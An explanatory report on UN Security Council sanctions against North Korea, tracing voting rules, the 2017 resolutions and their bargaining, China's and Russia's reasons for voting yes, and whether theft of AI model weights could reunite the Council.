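# The Security Council and North Korea, from the 2017 sanctions to the 2022 veto, and whether an AI theft could unite it again

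## How does the Security Council impose sanctions, and what had it done about North Korea by mid-2017?

The United Nations Security Council has 15 member states, and the UN Charter gives it the main responsibility for keeping international peace. It has imposed sanctions on North Korea (in UN documents the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) since October 2006 because of the country's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. In the second half of 2017 the Council voted unanimously three times for sanctions that reached most of North Korea's legal exports. In May 2022 China and Russia blocked the next round. Meanwhile, North Korean hackers have become an important source of foreign money for the state, and the most capable AI models have become worth stealing. Whether North Korea's theft of such a model could get the great powers to vote together again depends partly on what each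 of them wants and partly on the Council's rules for making decisions.

### Nine votes and no veto

Five of the Security Council's 15 members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten serve two-year elected terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a vote against by any of the five defeats a draft. The sanctions draft of May 2022 failed because China and Russia voted against it, although the other 13 members voted in favour, as the UN Security Council's *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2022) records.

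A permanent member can abstain without vetoing a resolution, although "concurring votes", read literally, would seem to require all five permanent members to vote in favour. The Council settled on this looser reading early on. In August 1947, during a debate on Indonesia, the British representative announced an abstention and asked members not to treat it as a veto. The Council's president, a Syrian diplomat, replied that this was already the accepted interpretation, and no member objected, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*. The United Nations' *Voting System* page now describes abstention as an option for a permanent member that does not fully agree with a text but does not want to block it.

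A resolution can therefore pass without the support of every permanent member, provided none of them votes against it. In principle, nine of the ten elected members could adopt one while all five permanent members abstained. China and Russia could have let the sanctions resolutions on North Korea pass by abstaining, which makes it more striking that they voted for every one between 2006 and 2017.

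Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that procedural matters need only nine votes and can't be vetoed. For example, a permanent member acting alone can't keep a subject off the Council's agenda, though it can block any substantive decision about it.

### What a resolution can do that a statement cannot

The Council imposes sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter. It first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then choose measures under Article 41, which covers everything short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. Article 42 covers the use of force.

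Resolution 1718, the first to put sanctions on North Korea, shows both steps. The United Nations (2006) printed it in full with a summary of the debate. The preamble treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to peace in general, then finds "a clear threat to international peace and security" in the test that North Korea had just announced. The next line invokes Chapter VII and, specifically, Article 41. Naming that article mattered to the votes because it meant that nobody could later read the resolution as permission to use force, which China's representative, Wang Guangya, firmly opposed at the same meeting.

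A resolution's verbs also affect whether states must comply. Article 25 of the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, so states have a legal duty to do what the Council "decides" they shall do. When it "calls upon" them to do something, it is generally only urging them. In Resolution 1718, the Council decided that states shall block arms sales to North Korea, but it called upon them to inspect cargo. Wang voted for the text, but even with the softer wording he recorded reservations about inspections in China's explanation of vote (a member's statement of its reasons for a vote).

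Besides resolutions, the Council issues presidential statements and press statements, which are weaker and can't impose new sanctions. Both need the agreement of all 15 members, so any elected member can block one, though it can't block a resolution alone. A presidential statement is adopted without a vote, and the president reads it out at a formal meeting. A press statement goes to the media and isn't an official Council document.

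On 6 October 2006 the Security Council issued a statement warning North Korea not to conduct a nuclear test, but North Korea conducted one three days later. A statement can still lead to action under existing sanctions. After North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009, Council members could agree only on a presidential statement, but under it the sanctions committee named new targets for the measures already in force.

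### Who drafts, who administers, who investigates

By custom, one member, called the penholder, drafts the Council's texts on a given subject. The United States is the penholder on North Korea. Other states can join as sponsors, as France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did in 2009, but the others negotiate over the American draft.

Resolution 1718 also created a committee to run the sanctions, known as the 1718 Committee. All 15 Council members sit on it. It adds people, companies and goods to the sanctions lists, rules on requests for exemptions, looks into alleged violations and reports to the Council every 90 days. It decides by consensus, so any member, permanent or not, can block a decision. To guard against deadlock, the drafters sometimes wrote a deadline into a resolution. In 2009, for instance, the Council gave the committee 30 days to adjust the lists and undertook to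 do so itself within another seven days if the committee had not acted. This fallback helps only if the Council can agree on changes that the committee could not.

The committee had no investigators of its own until June 2009, when resolution 1874 asked the Secretary-General to appoint up to seven specialists, called the Panel of Experts. The United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009) lists their tasks as gathering and analysing information on how states were applying the sanctions, especially on breaches, and recommending improvements. The Panel could not punish anyone, but it could put evidence about a ship or a bank account before the whole Council under the UN's name. Its mandate ran for one year at a time and each renewal required a new resolution, so Russia was able to end it in 2024 with a veto.

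### From weapons parts to whole industries

Between October 2006 and June 2017 the Council adopted seven sanctions resolutions on North Korea, all of them unanimously.

| Resolution | Trigger | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (14 October 2006) | First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Ban on heavy weapons, weapons technology and luxury goods; asset freezes and travel bans; the 1718 Committee |
| 1874 (12 June 2009) | Nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | Near-total arms embargo; procedure for inspecting ships; the Panel of Experts |
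| 2087 (22 January 2013) | Rocket launch, 12 December 2012 | More people and companies on the sanctions lists |
| 2094 (7 March 2013) | Nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | Duty to block money that could help the weapons programmes, and to inspect suspect cargo |
| 2270 (2 March 2016) | Nuclear test, 6 January 2016, and rocket launch, 7 February 2016 | First bans on mineral exports; ban on supplying aviation fuel; inspection of all cargo |
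| 2321 (30 November 2016) | Nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | Yearly cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2356 (2 June 2017) | Series of missile launches | More people and companies on the sanctions lists |

For the first decade, the Council's sanctions targeted the weapons programmes and whoever supplied or paid for them. The exception was a ban on luxury goods, aimed at the country's elite. Ordinary trade stayed legal, and the Council took care to protect it. Resolution 1874 required states to refuse fuel to North Korean ships that they had reason to think were carrying banned goods, but specified that this was not meant to affect legal economic activity.

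The members bargained carefully over how the same resolution would be enforced. A state with reasonable grounds for suspicion could inspect a ship on the high seas only if the country whose flag the ship flew consented. If that country refused, it had to send the ship to a convenient port for inspection. Nobody could board by force, a condition that China in particular insisted on, according to Arms Control Today. North Korea had said it would regard an attempt to board its ships as an act of war.

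In March 2016 the Council targeted North Korea's general revenue for the first time. Resolution 2270 banned the country's exports of gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore and rare earths outright. In an analysis included in North Korean Economy Watch's *UNSC adopts new DPRK sanctions* (2016), Mathieu Duchâtel of the European Council on Foreign Relations considered this a big step for China and Russia because it limited North Korea's income well beyond the illicit activities at issue.

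Coal and iron mattered far more, but the ban on them covered only sales that funded the weapons programmes, as West Hawaii Today's *UN approves toughest sanctions on North Korea in 20 years* noted at the time, and it exempted trade "exclusively for livelihood purposes". Because money is fungible, a buyer had no good way of knowing what its payment for coal would fund. The lawyers Rathbone and Jeydel, in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, call the exemption subjective and potentially unlimited. They date the first real effort to close off North Korea's main commodity trade to the next resolution, 2321, in November 2016. Duchâtel is right about when China and Russia accepted the principle, but numerical limits came only with 2321.

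From January 2017 North Korea could export no more than 7.5 million tonnes of coal a year, or $400,870,018 worth, whichever limit it hit first. Each buying country reported its purchases monthly. The Panel of Experts estimated the average price, the committee's secretary calculated the running total, and the UN published the volumes on a website. All states received warnings at 75 and 90 per cent of the cap, and had to stop buying for the year at 95 per cent. Dividing the dollar limit by the tonnage gives a price of about $53 a tonne. Above that price North Korea would reach the dollar limit first, so it could not earn more if coal prices rose further. The livelihood wording still applied as a condition on coal sold under the cap, but it no longer determined how much North Korea could sell.

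The financial measures changed in the same way. In 2009 the Council called upon states to withhold public support, such as export credits, from trade with North Korea where that support could contribute to its weapons programmes. In resolution 2321 it decided that states shall prohibit all public and private financial support for trade with North Korea, whether or not it could contribute to weapons, unless the committee approved a case in advance. The Council even banned the export of statues by North Korea, which earned foreign currency by building monuments abroad.

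The Council was taking longer to agree, though. It responded to the nuclear test of 2006 in five days, the 2009 test in 18, the 2013 test in 23, the January 2016 test in 56 and the September 2016 test in 82. Five cases don't prove much, but the growing delays are consistent with the idea that each round of sanctions required China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner, to give up more than the last.

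It was also unclear whether the measures worked. Arms Control Today's *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions* reported that in early 2016 the Panel of Experts itself saw "serious questions about the efficacy" of the sanctions. According to the same article, the Philippines held the *Jin Teng*, a ship listed in an annex to resolution 2270, in port and inspected it. Within three weeks of the resolution, the Council announced that the asset freeze no longer applied to the *Jin Teng* and three other ships, and the Philippines released it.

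Resolution 2356, in June 2017, only added names to the lists. North Korea could still sell coal up to the cap, sell seafood and textiles without limit, and import as much crude oil as anyone would supply. The three later resolutions of 2017 narrowed or closed these gaps.

### Model weights

All of these measures target things that someone has to ship, insure, pay for or carry across a border, so they are poorly suited to the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work, and whoever copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Unlike stealing a centrifuge, copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and anyone who later seizes the copy cannot be sure that it is the only one. As of early December 2026 there is no public report that North Korea has stolen the weights of a frontier model, though a company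 might not know of such a theft or might keep quiet about it. The known cases are of other kinds. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October the FBI blamed North Korea for taking more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, apparently through a software engineer's laptop. Kimsuky, another North Korean hacking group, has set up tools for running AI models on its own machines, according to Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026), but it can do that with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The outsiders who got into Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos through a contractor could use the model but did not thereby hold its weights, and Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* describes the suspects as hobbyists. The six Chinese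 firms in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) are accused of distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers, without access to its weights.

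## What did the three resolutions of 2017 ban, and what was bargained out of them?

By June 2017 the United States wanted much more than extra names on the sanctions lists. It had reportedly asked China for limits on North Korea's crude oil supply and an end to the state's income from workers abroad (Security Council Report, 2017). Observers expected China to refuse any new resolution unless North Korea tested a nuclear device or launched an intercontinental missile. North Korea did both within three months and launched another intercontinental missile in November. The Council responded with resolutions 2371, 2375 and 2397, which banned most of the trade that earlier sanctions had allowed.

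### August: coal, iron, lead and seafood

The Council adopted resolution 2371 on 5 August, after North Korea launched what it called intercontinental missiles on 3 and 28 July. The resolution banned all North Korean exports of coal, iron, iron ore, lead, lead ore and seafood, ending the coal cap and the livelihood exemption for iron.

The US Mission to the United Nations (2017) estimated the yearly loss at $401 million for coal, $300 million for seafood, $250 million for iron and iron ore and $110 million for lead and lead ore. That comes to about $1.06 billion, out of export earnings of roughly $3 billion. The coal figure almost exactly matches the yearly limit that resolution 2321 had set, so it seems to be the most that North Korea could still lawfully have earned from coal. What it had actually been earning may be quite different.

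The other provisions were milder. States could not raise the number of North Koreans they allowed to work, but those already abroad could stay. States also could not open new joint ventures with North Korean partners or put more money into existing ones. The Council froze the assets of the Foreign Trade Bank, the country's main foreign exchange bank, and let the 1718 Committee bar ships from ports worldwide if they had taken part in violations. The coal ban also exempted foreign coal, in practice Russian, that was exported through the North Korean port of Rajin.

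The United States and China worked on the text for several weeks before the other members received it on 4 August, a day before the vote. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Resolution Vote* (2017) records objections from Russia and some others that they had no time to study it or consult their capitals. Because the two governments bargained in private, there is little record of what Washington gave up. Comparing Resolution 2371 with the June demands gives some indication, since the resolution put no limit on fuel and froze the number of workers without sending anyone home.

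### September: from an oil embargo to a cap

Security Council texts date North Korea's sixth nuclear test to 2 September 2017, while accounts from Korea give 3 September. The test took place around noon on 3 September local time, when it was still late evening on 2 September in New York, where the Council sits. For the same reason, the Council dates the November missile launch to the 28th, while *UN Security Council Adopts Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates it to 29 November and the Council's vote to "December 23 (December 22, New York time)".

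The Council adopted resolution 2375 on 11 September, about eight days after the test, although its responses to nuclear tests had been getting slower. Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017) explained before the vote that the United States and China usually agreed a text before the other members saw it. This time the United States sent its opening draft to all 15 members on 6 September, with a vote planned for five days later. That draft, the *Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017), can be compared with the adopted text.

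| Subject | US draft, 6 September | Resolution 2375, 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Ban on all crude oil, refined products, condensates and natural gas liquids | Ban on condensates and natural gas liquids; cap on refined products; freeze on crude oil |
| Ships on the high seas | Inspection of certain ships without consent, by force if necessary | Inspection only with the consent of the flag state |
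| Kim Jong Un | Travel ban and asset freeze | No sanctions |
| Ruling party and government | Freeze on all their assets abroad | No general freeze |
| Sanctions lists | Five people and seven organisations | One person and three organisations |
| Workers abroad | No new permits; expulsion of workers sending money to the government | No new permits; existing contracts continue |
| Joint ventures | Closure within 90 days | Closure within 120 days, with exemptions |
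| Foreign coal through Rajin | End of the exemption | Exemption stays |
| Textile exports | Ban | Ban, with 90 days to deliver on existing contracts |

As press reports said at the time, the 6 September draft included a full oil embargo, sanctions on Kim Jong Un and permission to board ships by force. Its oil paragraph covered crude oil and every refined product, with no exception for civilian needs.

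The draft put Kim on the list for a travel ban and asset freeze, together with his sister Kim Yo Jong and three other officials. A separate paragraph froze everything that Kim, the Workers' Party or the government owned or controlled abroad, and forbade anyone to make funds available to them. It made exceptions for embassies and for purposes such as humanitarian aid that the 1718 Committee approved in advance. Since the state runs most of North Korea's economy, this paragraph, read literally, could have stopped nearly every payment to the country.

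The 6 September draft would have allowed "all necessary measures", the Council's customary phrase for force, against ships already under a UN asset freeze and any that the 1718 Committee chose for inspection without consent. Because the committee decides by consensus, China or Russia could have kept new ships off its list, but neither could have stopped the US Navy from boarding those already under the freeze. The draft's annex names nine ships but only bans them from ports, so the Associated Press (2017) was slightly wrong to report that the United States had wanted authority to board those nine by force. The draft also invoked Chapter VII without mentioning Article 41, which covers measures short of force.

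The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* restores the reference to Article 41 and keeps the 2009 rule that inspections on the high seas need the flag state's consent. It adds that if the flag state neither consents nor sends the ship to a port, the committee considers sanctioning the ship. If all 15 committee members agree to do so, the flag state must strike the ship from its register.

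According to Security Council Report, several members had worried about the legal implications of boarding ships by force. China had long resisted an oil embargo. China and Russia both employed many North Koreans and were especially reluctant to expel them. The United States seems to have kept the Rajin exemption as a concession to both countries. ECFR's *Trump Administration Pulls Back from Aggressive U.N. Resolution on North Korea* reported that Nikki Haley, the US ambassador, dropped the embargo and the use of force when faced with a possible double veto.

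One more concession seems to have come on the last day. According to Security Council Report, the version that the United States finalised on Sunday night required states to tell the committee by 15 December how many North Koreans were still working under existing contracts and when those contracts would end. The text that the Council adopted on Monday has no such requirement, so states could let existing workers stay without reporting how many there were.

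The United States still won substantial new restrictions. In August the Council had barred only new joint ventures, but five weeks later it told states to close existing ones too, except for Chinese hydropower projects, the Rajin railway and port, and any others the committee approved. It also banned textile exports. Reuters' *U.N. Security Council unanimously steps up sanctions against North Korea* (2017) reported that textiles were the country's second-largest export in 2016, after coal and other minerals, and were worth $752 million, with nearly 80 per cent going to China. Rathbone and Jeydel, lawyers at Steptoe, note that textiles also employed many North Koreans, more than the commodities banned earlier.

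The state probably lost much less than $752 million, however, because the export figure includes the value of Chinese cloth. In *Impact of UNSC Resolution 2375 on DPRK Oil Imports*, the energy analysts von Hippel and Hayes (2017) point out that Chinese firms sent cut cloth to North Korea, had it sewn there and took the clothes back. The analysts thought North Korea's net income from the business might be a few hundred million dollars a year.

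### December: workers, machinery and a late change

After the missile launch of 28 November, Council members did not at first seem to want another sanctions resolution, as Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017) noted on the day of the vote. The United States returned to its usual method of discussing a text with China first, which took about a week. It gave the draft to the other members on the morning of 21 December, and the Council adopted it as resolution 2397 the next afternoon.

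The resolution banned most of what North Korea could still export: food and farm products, machinery, electrical equipment, stone, wood and ships. For the first time, the Council also banned a wide range of ordinary imports, including industrial machinery, vehicles, iron, steel and other metals. It defined the machinery by customs chapters 84 and 85, which also cover computers and chips. States now had to seize ships in their ports if they had reasonable grounds to believe the ships had broken the sanctions, and could do so in their territorial waters. These provisions did not cover the high seas, which made them easier for members to accept.

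The US Mission to the United Nations' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) estimated that the new export bans would cost North Korea at least $200 million a year. The banned imports had been worth nearly $1.2 billion in 2016, about 30 per cent of North Korea's total imports, but that was money spent on goods, so it can't be added to the lost export income. The US Mission also believed that the state took more than $500 million a year from nearly 100,000 workers abroad, about 50,000 of them in China and 30,000 in Russia.

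The American estimates for the goods banned in August, September and December add up to about $2 billion a year, compared with exports of roughly $3 billion. The US Mission said that the resolutions before 2397 had already banned sectors earning around 90 per cent of export revenue. That higher share probably includes the coal and metals that the Council had restricted before August. All these figures depend on states enforcing the bans and North Korea finding no other buyers, so they are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

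In December Washington also recovered some of what it had given up in September. The Council froze the assets of the Ministry of the People's Armed Forces, which the United States had dropped from the draft of resolution 2375 three months earlier. It required nearly all North Koreans earning income abroad to go home, whereas the September draft had covered only those sending money to the government. The December resolution still did not cut crude oil supplies, authorize boarding ships by force or sanction Kim himself, all of which the United States had sought in September.

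The deadline for sending North Korean workers home was extended twice during bargaining. The United States first proposed less than 12 months, and China got it extended to 12, the deadline in the draft of 21 December. Russia then wanted more time, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* requires states to send the workers home "immediately but no later than 24 months" after its adoption, which meant by 22 December 2019. It exempts people whom international law protects from return, such as refugees. The resolution also calls for a report from states after 15 months, with an explanation if fewer than half their workers had left by the end of the first year.

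After voting in favour, Vladimir Safronkov, Russia's deputy ambassador, complained to the Council that members had to agree such resolutions under "artificial time pressure" and that the sponsors had changed the wording a minute before the vote, TASS reported. Russia had asked for that change, and Safronkov called 24 months the minimum his country could accept, for logistical reasons. He objected to having to win the change at the last moment, after what he called gruelling efforts. He also regretted that the sponsors had ignored Russia's call for all sides to stop escalating.

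Security Council Report's account from before the vote still gave 12 months, which fits the timing of the change. It also had 19 people on the sanctions list, while the adopted text has 16, mostly representatives of North Korean banks abroad. China had already objected to some higher-ranking officials the United States wanted to include. Haley thanked the Chinese delegation for its work on the text, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017).

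### How much fuel did North Korea lose?

The United States estimated that before the sanctions, North Korea imported 4.5 million barrels of refined products, such as petrol and diesel, and 4 million barrels of crude oil a year. Resolution 2375 capped imports of refined products at 500,000 barrels for the last three months of 2017 and 2 million barrels a year from January 2018. Before the yearly cap took effect, resolution 2397 lowered it to 500,000 barrels a year.

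| Million barrels a year | Before | Under 2375 | Under 2397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined products | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Crude oil | 4.0 | about 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 8.5 | about 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Cut in refined products | | 56% | 89% |
| Cut in total | | 29% | 47% |

Cutting refined oil imports from 4.5 million barrels to 2 million is a reduction of 56 per cent, and cutting them from 4.5 million to 500,000 is a reduction of 89 per cent. News reports sometimes confused the two cuts. ECFR's article said that resolution 2375 aimed to reduce refined oil imports by nearly a third, but that is roughly the cut in all oil imports, including crude.

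Reuters had the 4.5 million figure from an unnamed US official, and the US Mission published the same number, so these count as one source. BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017) called it a fresh estimate of a quantity that had been hard to determine because official and consistent data were scarce. Von Hippel and Hayes offer something closer to an independent check. They believed that many fuel shipments never appeared in customs records, so they estimated what North Korea's vehicles, machines and households would need. Their range was 4 to 5 million barrels, with an upper estimate of 5.17 million.

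If the upper estimate is right, the cut under resolution 2375 was 61 per cent instead of 56. The same baseline would make the December cut about 90 per cent, close to the American figure of 89. So the baseline is plausible, and the error in it matters less as the cap falls. Unreported shipments are the bigger problem, because the committee's secretary, who tracked deliveries against the cap as with coal, could count only what states reported.

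The cap also limited barrels rather than energy. Von Hippel and Hayes observe that a barrel of heavy fuel oil contains more energy than a barrel of petrol, so North Korea could change how much energy it got under the same cap by changing its mix of fuels. They thought, however, that its existing vehicles and equipment left it little room to do so quickly.

The Council never cut off crude oil. Most of it came from China through a pipeline to Sinuiju, where North Korea has a refinery, and fuel refined there from this crude did not count towards the cap on imported products. Under resolution 2375, no state could supply more crude in a year than it had supplied in the 12 months before the resolution was adopted. The resolution gave no figure for this limit, and compliance was hard to check from outside because China had last published its crude exports to North Korea for 2013.

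Resolution 2397 replaced this with a fixed limit of 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons a year from all suppliers combined, and required them to report every 90 days. Von Hippel and Hayes had estimated the Chinese supply at about 500,000 tonnes, so the limit probably did not reduce it. The United States had wanted lower limits on both crude and refined fuel, but had to compromise with China. As a result, North Korea could still lawfully import a little over half as much oil as before.

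In September, Von Hippel and Hayes doubted that the fuel cuts would slow the weapons programmes, because the armed forces would get fuel first and probably had large stocks, leaving civilians to bear most of the shortage. They listed seven ways North Korea could save or replace oil, worth the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of crude a year. That was more than resolution 2375 cut, but slightly less than the 4-million-barrel gap between the old imports and the December cap. They also warned that North Korea would adapt to each cut, leaving the Council with less leverage later.

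### What paragraph 28 promised

Resolutions before 2397 had ended with a general warning that the Council was determined to take "further significant measures" after another nuclear test or launch. The September draft copied this warning from resolution 2321, and the Council kept it in resolution 2375. Paragraph 28 of resolution 2397 repeats the warning and also commits the Council to a specific response. If North Korea conducts another nuclear test or launches a missile of intercontinental range, the Council "will take action to restrict further the export to the DPRK of petroleum".

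The added words are firmer because the Council "decides" that it will act, where before it had only expressed its determination, and because it names the product it will restrict. The trigger is also narrower than in the general warning. A short-range missile launch would not set it off, but a launch that helps to develop an intercontinental missile would, even if the missile launched could not fly that far.

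Paragraph 28 gives no amount or deadline for the cut, so a very small one would satisfy the wording, and "petroleum" could mean crude oil, refined products or both. The US Mission said the paragraph committed the Council to further reductions, but also called it "a strong new political signal", which may be the better description. After a test, the cap stays the same and states have no new duty under the paragraph until the Council adopts another resolution. Nothing in paragraph 28 stops a permanent member from vetoing that resolution, as China and Russia did in May 2022.

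## Why did China and Russia vote for sanctions in 2017?

China and Russia could have abstained, and all three resolutions would still have passed. Scholars and officials have explained their yes votes by a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, fear of an American war in Korea, US pressure on Chinese banks and trade, anger at Kim Jong Un, a wish to control the text, and the option of not enforcing the sanctions later. Several of these explanations could be true at once. The record best fits the view that China made a bargain under American pressure, at a time when North Korea's missile tests were also damaging Chinese interests. Russia had less at stake and mostly followed China.

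### What China said it was voting for

Straight after the August vote on resolution 2371, China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said that North Korea's launches violated the Council's resolutions and defied the entire international community, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *8019th meeting* (2017). He described the resolution as having three parts: more sanctions on the weapons programmes, protection for trade and aid that it did not ban, and a call to resume the Six-Party Talks, in which the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States had negotiated over the nuclear programme in the 2000s. China expected everyone to carry out all three parts, so by Liu's account it was also voting for a return to talks.

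Liu then repeated four American assurances, which he called the "four no's". The United States had said that it did not seek to change the North Korean regime, did not seek the regime's collapse, was in no hurry to reunify Korea, and would not send its troops across the 38th parallel, which runs close to the border between the two Koreas. The assurances partly addressed a fear that a forced reunification would bring US forces nearer to the Chinese and Russian borders. Gabuev (2017), in *A Russian Perspective on the Impact of Sanctions*, lists this among Moscow's main worries. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, mentioned similar promises at the same meeting and said he hoped the US Secretary of State had been sincere. Putting the assurances on the record perhaps made them a little more awkward for Washington to break, but they were still only promises, and Liu asked the United States to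 turn them into policy.

He also raised a dispute that the resolution did not address. The United States was installing a missile defence system, Terminal High Altitude Area Defence (THAAD), in South Korea. Liu said that THAAD would not stop North Korea's tests but would seriously upset the region's strategic balance and harm China's security. He urged the countries involved to halt the deployment and dismantle the equipment. *China and the Korean Peninsula* (Chang, 2017) describes how China tried to punish South Korea for accepting the system.

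China and Russia had made a joint proposal on 4 July, which Liu called "suspension for suspension". North Korea would stop its nuclear and missile activities, and the United States and South Korea would stop their large military exercises. Haley had ruled this out earlier in the meeting, saying the exercises had taken place for nearly 40 years and would continue. So China voted yes without getting anything on THAAD or the exercises, though it may have traded its vote for something else.

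The four no's suggest that Beijing took the risk of American intervention seriously. But the Council voted on Saturday 5 August, three days before the most famous threat of that summer. On Tuesday 8 August, Trump warned that North Korea would meet "fire and fury" if it threatened the United States, as The Wire reported in a Reuters story, so that threat can't explain the vote.

The threat could have influenced the September and December votes. Vladimir Putin warned on 5 September that "military hysteria" could end in a planet-wide disaster, according to the Kremlin's *Vladimir Putin's news conference following BRICS Summit* (2017). When China and Russia voted for resolution 2375 six days later, they also warned the United States not to try to overthrow Kim, Bloomberg reported. A government that fears a war has reason to support sanctions as an alternative and to keep any permission for force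 out of the text, as both governments did in September.

It is harder to say how likely they thought a war was. Gary Samore, a former presidential adviser on arms control, said in Russia Matters' *On Russia's Role in Resolving the North Korea Crisis* (2017) that people in Washington generally agreed that a strike on the North's weapons was impractical and could easily start a wider conflict. Beijing could follow that debate, so it may have thought war unlikely and still been willing to accept some losses to reduce the risk.

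### Kim's missiles and China's patience

China and Russia had voted for resolutions against North Korea's nuclear program since 2006, so a shared interest in non-proliferation can't by itself explain why they accepted much heavier sanctions in 2017. Samore, speaking to Russia Matters, pointed to the range of North Korea's missiles. China had previously supported broad economic sanctions only after nuclear tests, as in both rounds of 2016, but in August 2017 it supported them after tests of missiles with intercontinental range. Samore took this as a warning to Kim that another such test would bring more sanctions. Another test did bring more sanctions in December.

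He also thought that Kim, by advancing the weapons programmes so aggressively, had forced China to support more sanctions than it would have otherwise. Kim was much more willing than his father to risk angering China. The sixth nuclear test cast a shadow over a summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) that China was hosting, as Baev (2017) noted in *Putin Goes East, but Offers No Solution for North Korean Problem*. On 7 September, four days before the vote, China said publicly that it agreed the UN should take more action but still wanted dialogue, according to Reuters' *China Is Backing More UN Sanctions Against North Korea* (2017).

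The political scientist Inhan Kim argues that China's compliance with sanctions depends on its own need to discipline Pyongyang and on how hard Washington pushes. Until the end of the Obama administration, American pressure was weak and North Korea's nuclear capabilities were limited, so China did little. He says China began to block North Korea's exports of natural resources in early 2017. This suggests that Chinese policy was already changing months before the Council voted for the August resolution. But Trump took office at about the same time, so the timing can't separate China's own motives from American pressure.

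Gordon Chang, a persistent critic of Beijing, doubts that China's attitude to North Korea had changed. He argues that Chinese leaders see the North as a weapon against Washington and others, and will not use their leverage to disarm the Kim family, "at least in the absence of intense pressure from the United States". Even he therefore allows that American pressure could change China's behaviour.

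### What the United States could do alone

In the summer of 2017, the US Treasury was preparing to sanction Chinese banks and other firms for alleged ties to North Korea's military programmes. Such penalties on foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned country are called secondary sanctions. The White House was also about to open an investigation into Chinese intellectual property violations. US officials and UN diplomats told Reuters, in a story carried by The Wire, that the threat of secondary sanctions and the pressure on trade had helped persuade China to drop its opposition to the August resolution. "It played an important role to get China on board," said one diplomat, who was not named. The American officials had an interest in showing that their pressure worked.

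The order of events supports them up to a point. The White House planned to announce the trade investigation on Friday 4 August but postponed it. Politico reported, and Axios confirmed, that State Department and UN officials had warned that the announcement could ruin the chance of getting China's support. China voted for the resolution on 5 August, and its banks then got a temporary reprieve. These officials evidently thought the threat was useful only as long as the United States did not carry it out.

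Trump signed the order for the trade investigation later in August, BNN reported, but China still voted for sanctions in September and December, so the delay can't explain all three votes. But Trump had only ordered an investigation, and he could still threaten tariffs. Samore said Trump had told Xi Jinping directly that the United States would soften its economic demands if China helped to pressure North Korea, and toughen them if it didn't.

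Penalties on Chinese banks might have been the stronger threat. The Atlantic's *Why China Isn't Doing More to Stop North Korea* describes an argument that these banks value access to the US financial system so much that they would press their own leaders to change course if they expected to be targeted next. American sanctions had already pushed China to reduce its trade and financial ties with Iran. The article also describes the Trump administration as reluctant to penalize Chinese banks on a large scale, partly for fear of a trade war.

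In 38 North's *UNSCR 2375* (2017), Joseph DeThomas thought the United States might have published its September draft to force a Chinese veto, which it could then use to justify wide secondary sanctions. Instead, the United States settled for a much weaker text. DeThomas could not tell what, if anything, Washington and Beijing had arranged in private. He mentioned reports that several large Chinese state banks were winding up their North Korean business, but he could not confirm them.

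Erik Voeten's "Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action" (*American Political Science Review*, 2001) described the logic of such threats. A veto defeats a resolution but leaves the United States its "outside option", which is whatever it can do without the Council. A member considering a veto should therefore compare the resolution with what the United States would probably do alone, which may be worse for that member. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied the argument to Syria, where the United States had threatened to use force and then agreed with Russia on a plan to remove the country's chemical weapons.

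Suppose, purely for illustration, that a resolution would do China 2 units of harm, counting both lost trade and added risk on its border, and that unilateral US action would do it 5. If China vetoes the resolution, the United States either acts alone or does nothing, and China is unharmed if it does nothing. If the probability that the United States acts is *p*, the expected harm from a veto is 5 × *p*, which is greater than 2 when *p* is greater than 2/5. So China should let the resolution pass if it thinks unilateral action is more than 40 per cent likely, and veto it if it thinks the probability is lower.

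Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Illustrative case | Cost of accepting | Cost of US action | China accepts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Harsher resolution | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Resolution that China enforces loosely | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 20% chance that the US acts even after a resolution | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 | 60% |
| US action means war | 2 | 50 | 4% |

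A full oil embargo would have needed a much more believable threat behind it than a cap on fuel did, which may be why the United States gave up so much of its September draft. In Voeten's model, too, the resolution that passes is usually not the superpower's first choice. If war would be disastrous for China, even a small chance of it could be enough to win China's vote.

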